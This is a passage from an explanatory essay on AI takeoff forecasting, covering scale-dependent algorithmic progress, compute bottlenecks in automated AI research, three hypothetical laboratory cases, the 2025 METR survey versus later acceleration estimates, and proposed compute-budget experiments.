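Better algorithms do not reduce the compute an experiment needs if the experiment has to grow with the largest models. Josephson therefore writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that a key point of dispute is whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

Scale-dependent innovations also inflate estimates of r. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company used the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 algorithms might match that model with 2.5 × 10²⁵,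 so the gain at fixed compute is only 2.5-fold.

Davidson thinks the effect is probably small when companies measure progress this often. But in this example it would lower r by about a quarter, enough to take it from 1.2 to 0.9. The simulation's median already includes a larger cut for this reason, so subtracting the effect again would count it twice. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the net effect unclear, because some earlier analyses also underestimated how fast software was improving.

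Long training runs also slow progress, because researchers often need the result of one test before they can design the next. Companies can use better algorithms to shorten runs, but they then gain less capability. In an example from Eth and Davidson, training becomes 30 times as efficient. A company uses a factor of three to cut a two-month run to 20 days, and the remaining factor of ten to train a stronger model. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after five doublings of software, in this version it doubles after six. The probabilities in their results changed by at most two percentage points. But this version assumes that companies can keep shortening runs indefinitely, which may be untrue if some tests have a minimum length.

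### Three cases

The effect of better experiments on takeoff speed depends on how much waste agents can remove and on whether tests then keep needing less compute. Three hypothetical laboratories illustrate this. In each, the number of chips is fixed, experiments are the only bottleneck, and every doubling of software efficiency takes twice as many useful tests as the last. Without better experiments, the first doubling would take six months, which is Eth and Davidson's rough figure for recent progress.

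The first laboratory wastes 80% of its experiment compute on bugs, oversized tests and runs that could not change any decision. Its agents remove all of this waste, so each GPU-hour produces five times as much progress. Nearly all its tests can be small, and the compute they need falls as fast as software improves.

The second laboratory also wastes 80% of its experiment compute, but three-quarters of that waste comes from faults and false leads that show up only near full size. Agents could find these only by running the tests they are trying to avoid, so they can remove only the other quarter of the waste, or 20% of the total. The remaining tests grow with the largest models, so the compute they need doesn't fall.

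The third laboratory already experiments well and wastes only 10%. Its agents remove that waste, and its tests become cheaper in step with software.

| Laboratory | Initial speed-up | Months for each doubling | Software gain in first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large removable waste | 5 times | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1,000-fold |
| Waste that only full-size runs can remove | 1.25 times | 4.8, 9.6, 19.2 | 3.5-fold |
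| Little waste | 1.1 times | 5.4, 5.4, 5.4 | 4.7-fold |

The recent pace of one doubling every six months is a fourfold gain a year. Only the first laboratory does much better. If its compute also kept growing, and growing compute supplied half of AI progress as before, its overall progress would be about three times as fast. The second laboratory's progress is slower than the recent pace after a single doubling.

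Sherburn found that the best model was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempts, which means it used about 57% less compute per unit of progress. This result would fall between the first and third cases, but it comes from eight small problems and provides little evidence about the second case.

None of the three laboratories accelerates after its initial speed-up, because ideas become harder to find at least as fast as testing becomes more efficient. If each doubling took only 1.5 times as many tests as the last, the first laboratory would complete ten doublings in 4.5 months instead of 12. The third, which had little waste to remove, would also accelerate, with each doubling taking a quarter less time than the last. The second would still slow down.

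### The 2025 forecasts and what followed

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) reported a pilot survey of eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting other events. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether AI progress would become three times as fast, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

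The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI systems did better than people on open-ended research projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. Success on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would make little difference, since many participants already expected it by 2027. All these figures are only suggestive because there were so few participants.

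In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress over the past year had been nearly twice as fast as before. This does not yet meet the survey's threshold, which is three times the old pace, averaged over two years. If the two measures were comparable, Anthropic would have to average about 4.1 times the old pace over the following year to meet the threshold by October 2027. The measures are not fully comparable, because METR used a benchmark index and a more recent baseline, and studied only one company.

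The acceleration still surprised some forecasters who expect a fast takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect AI systems to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

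But the cause of the acceleration matters for such forecasts, because a takeoff on a fixed supply of chips would not have the help of added compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Counting that extra compute lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half, which would put AI's contribution below about 1.45-fold.

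Davidson changed his mind only slightly about compute bottlenecks, but he became much more confident that better AI models supply a lot of extra research labour.

Forecasts are also sensitive to how fast AI judgement improves. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies Lifland and colleagues' model by separating two skills: choosing small experiments whose results carry over to large models, and recognising whether a better score reflects a real improvement. In the modified model, AI systems surpass top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027 if both skills improve equally fast, or in February 2029 if the second improves only a sixth as fast.

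### Testing the compute bottleneck

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate needs experiments because the existing data are too poor to settle it. Paper counts leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a part of the transformer that owes much to computer vision. Figures for one company's staff and compute leave out what the company learns from outside researchers. Another problem is that economists designed the standard growth model for research inputs that grow by a few percent a year. With infinitely many researchers, the model would predict infinite progress at once, with no wait for experiments to finish.

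AI agents would suit the proposed trial of randomly assigned compute budgets well, because every group could use identical copies for the same amount of time. One group might get the normal budget, another a tenth of it, and another a hundredth. To compare the results fairly, the organisers would retest each group's best methods on the same larger models.

Cutting compute is also cheaper than adding labour, and it tests the same formula. With equal weights on labour and compute, a group with 1% of the normal compute budget should progress at 10% of the normal pace if the elasticity of substitution is 1, and at 3.9% if it is 0.71. Many repeated trials could distinguish between these two predictions if progress were measured reliably.

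The trial could also check a guess behind one of the estimates in Forethought's simulation. AI researchers interviewed for AI 2027 thought they would be 40% slower with only a tenth of their compute. With equal weights, the formula predicts a slowdown of about two-thirds at an elasticity of 1 and three-quarters at 0.71. If the researchers are right, compute matters much less than equal weights imply.

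Ho and Whitfill also suggest separating the effects of data and algorithms, and testing how well methods discovered in small runs work in large ones. Patel and Han later separated these effects in small training runs. Davidson wants AI companies to publish how much their new algorithms help when models are trained with the previous year's compute. A company could measure this with one extra training run at that smaller scale.

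Such tests would leave some uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that researchers might interpret the results with a flawed model, and that checking whether a method works at the largest scale requires a training run of that size. Few organisations outside the leading AI companies have enough chips for such a run.
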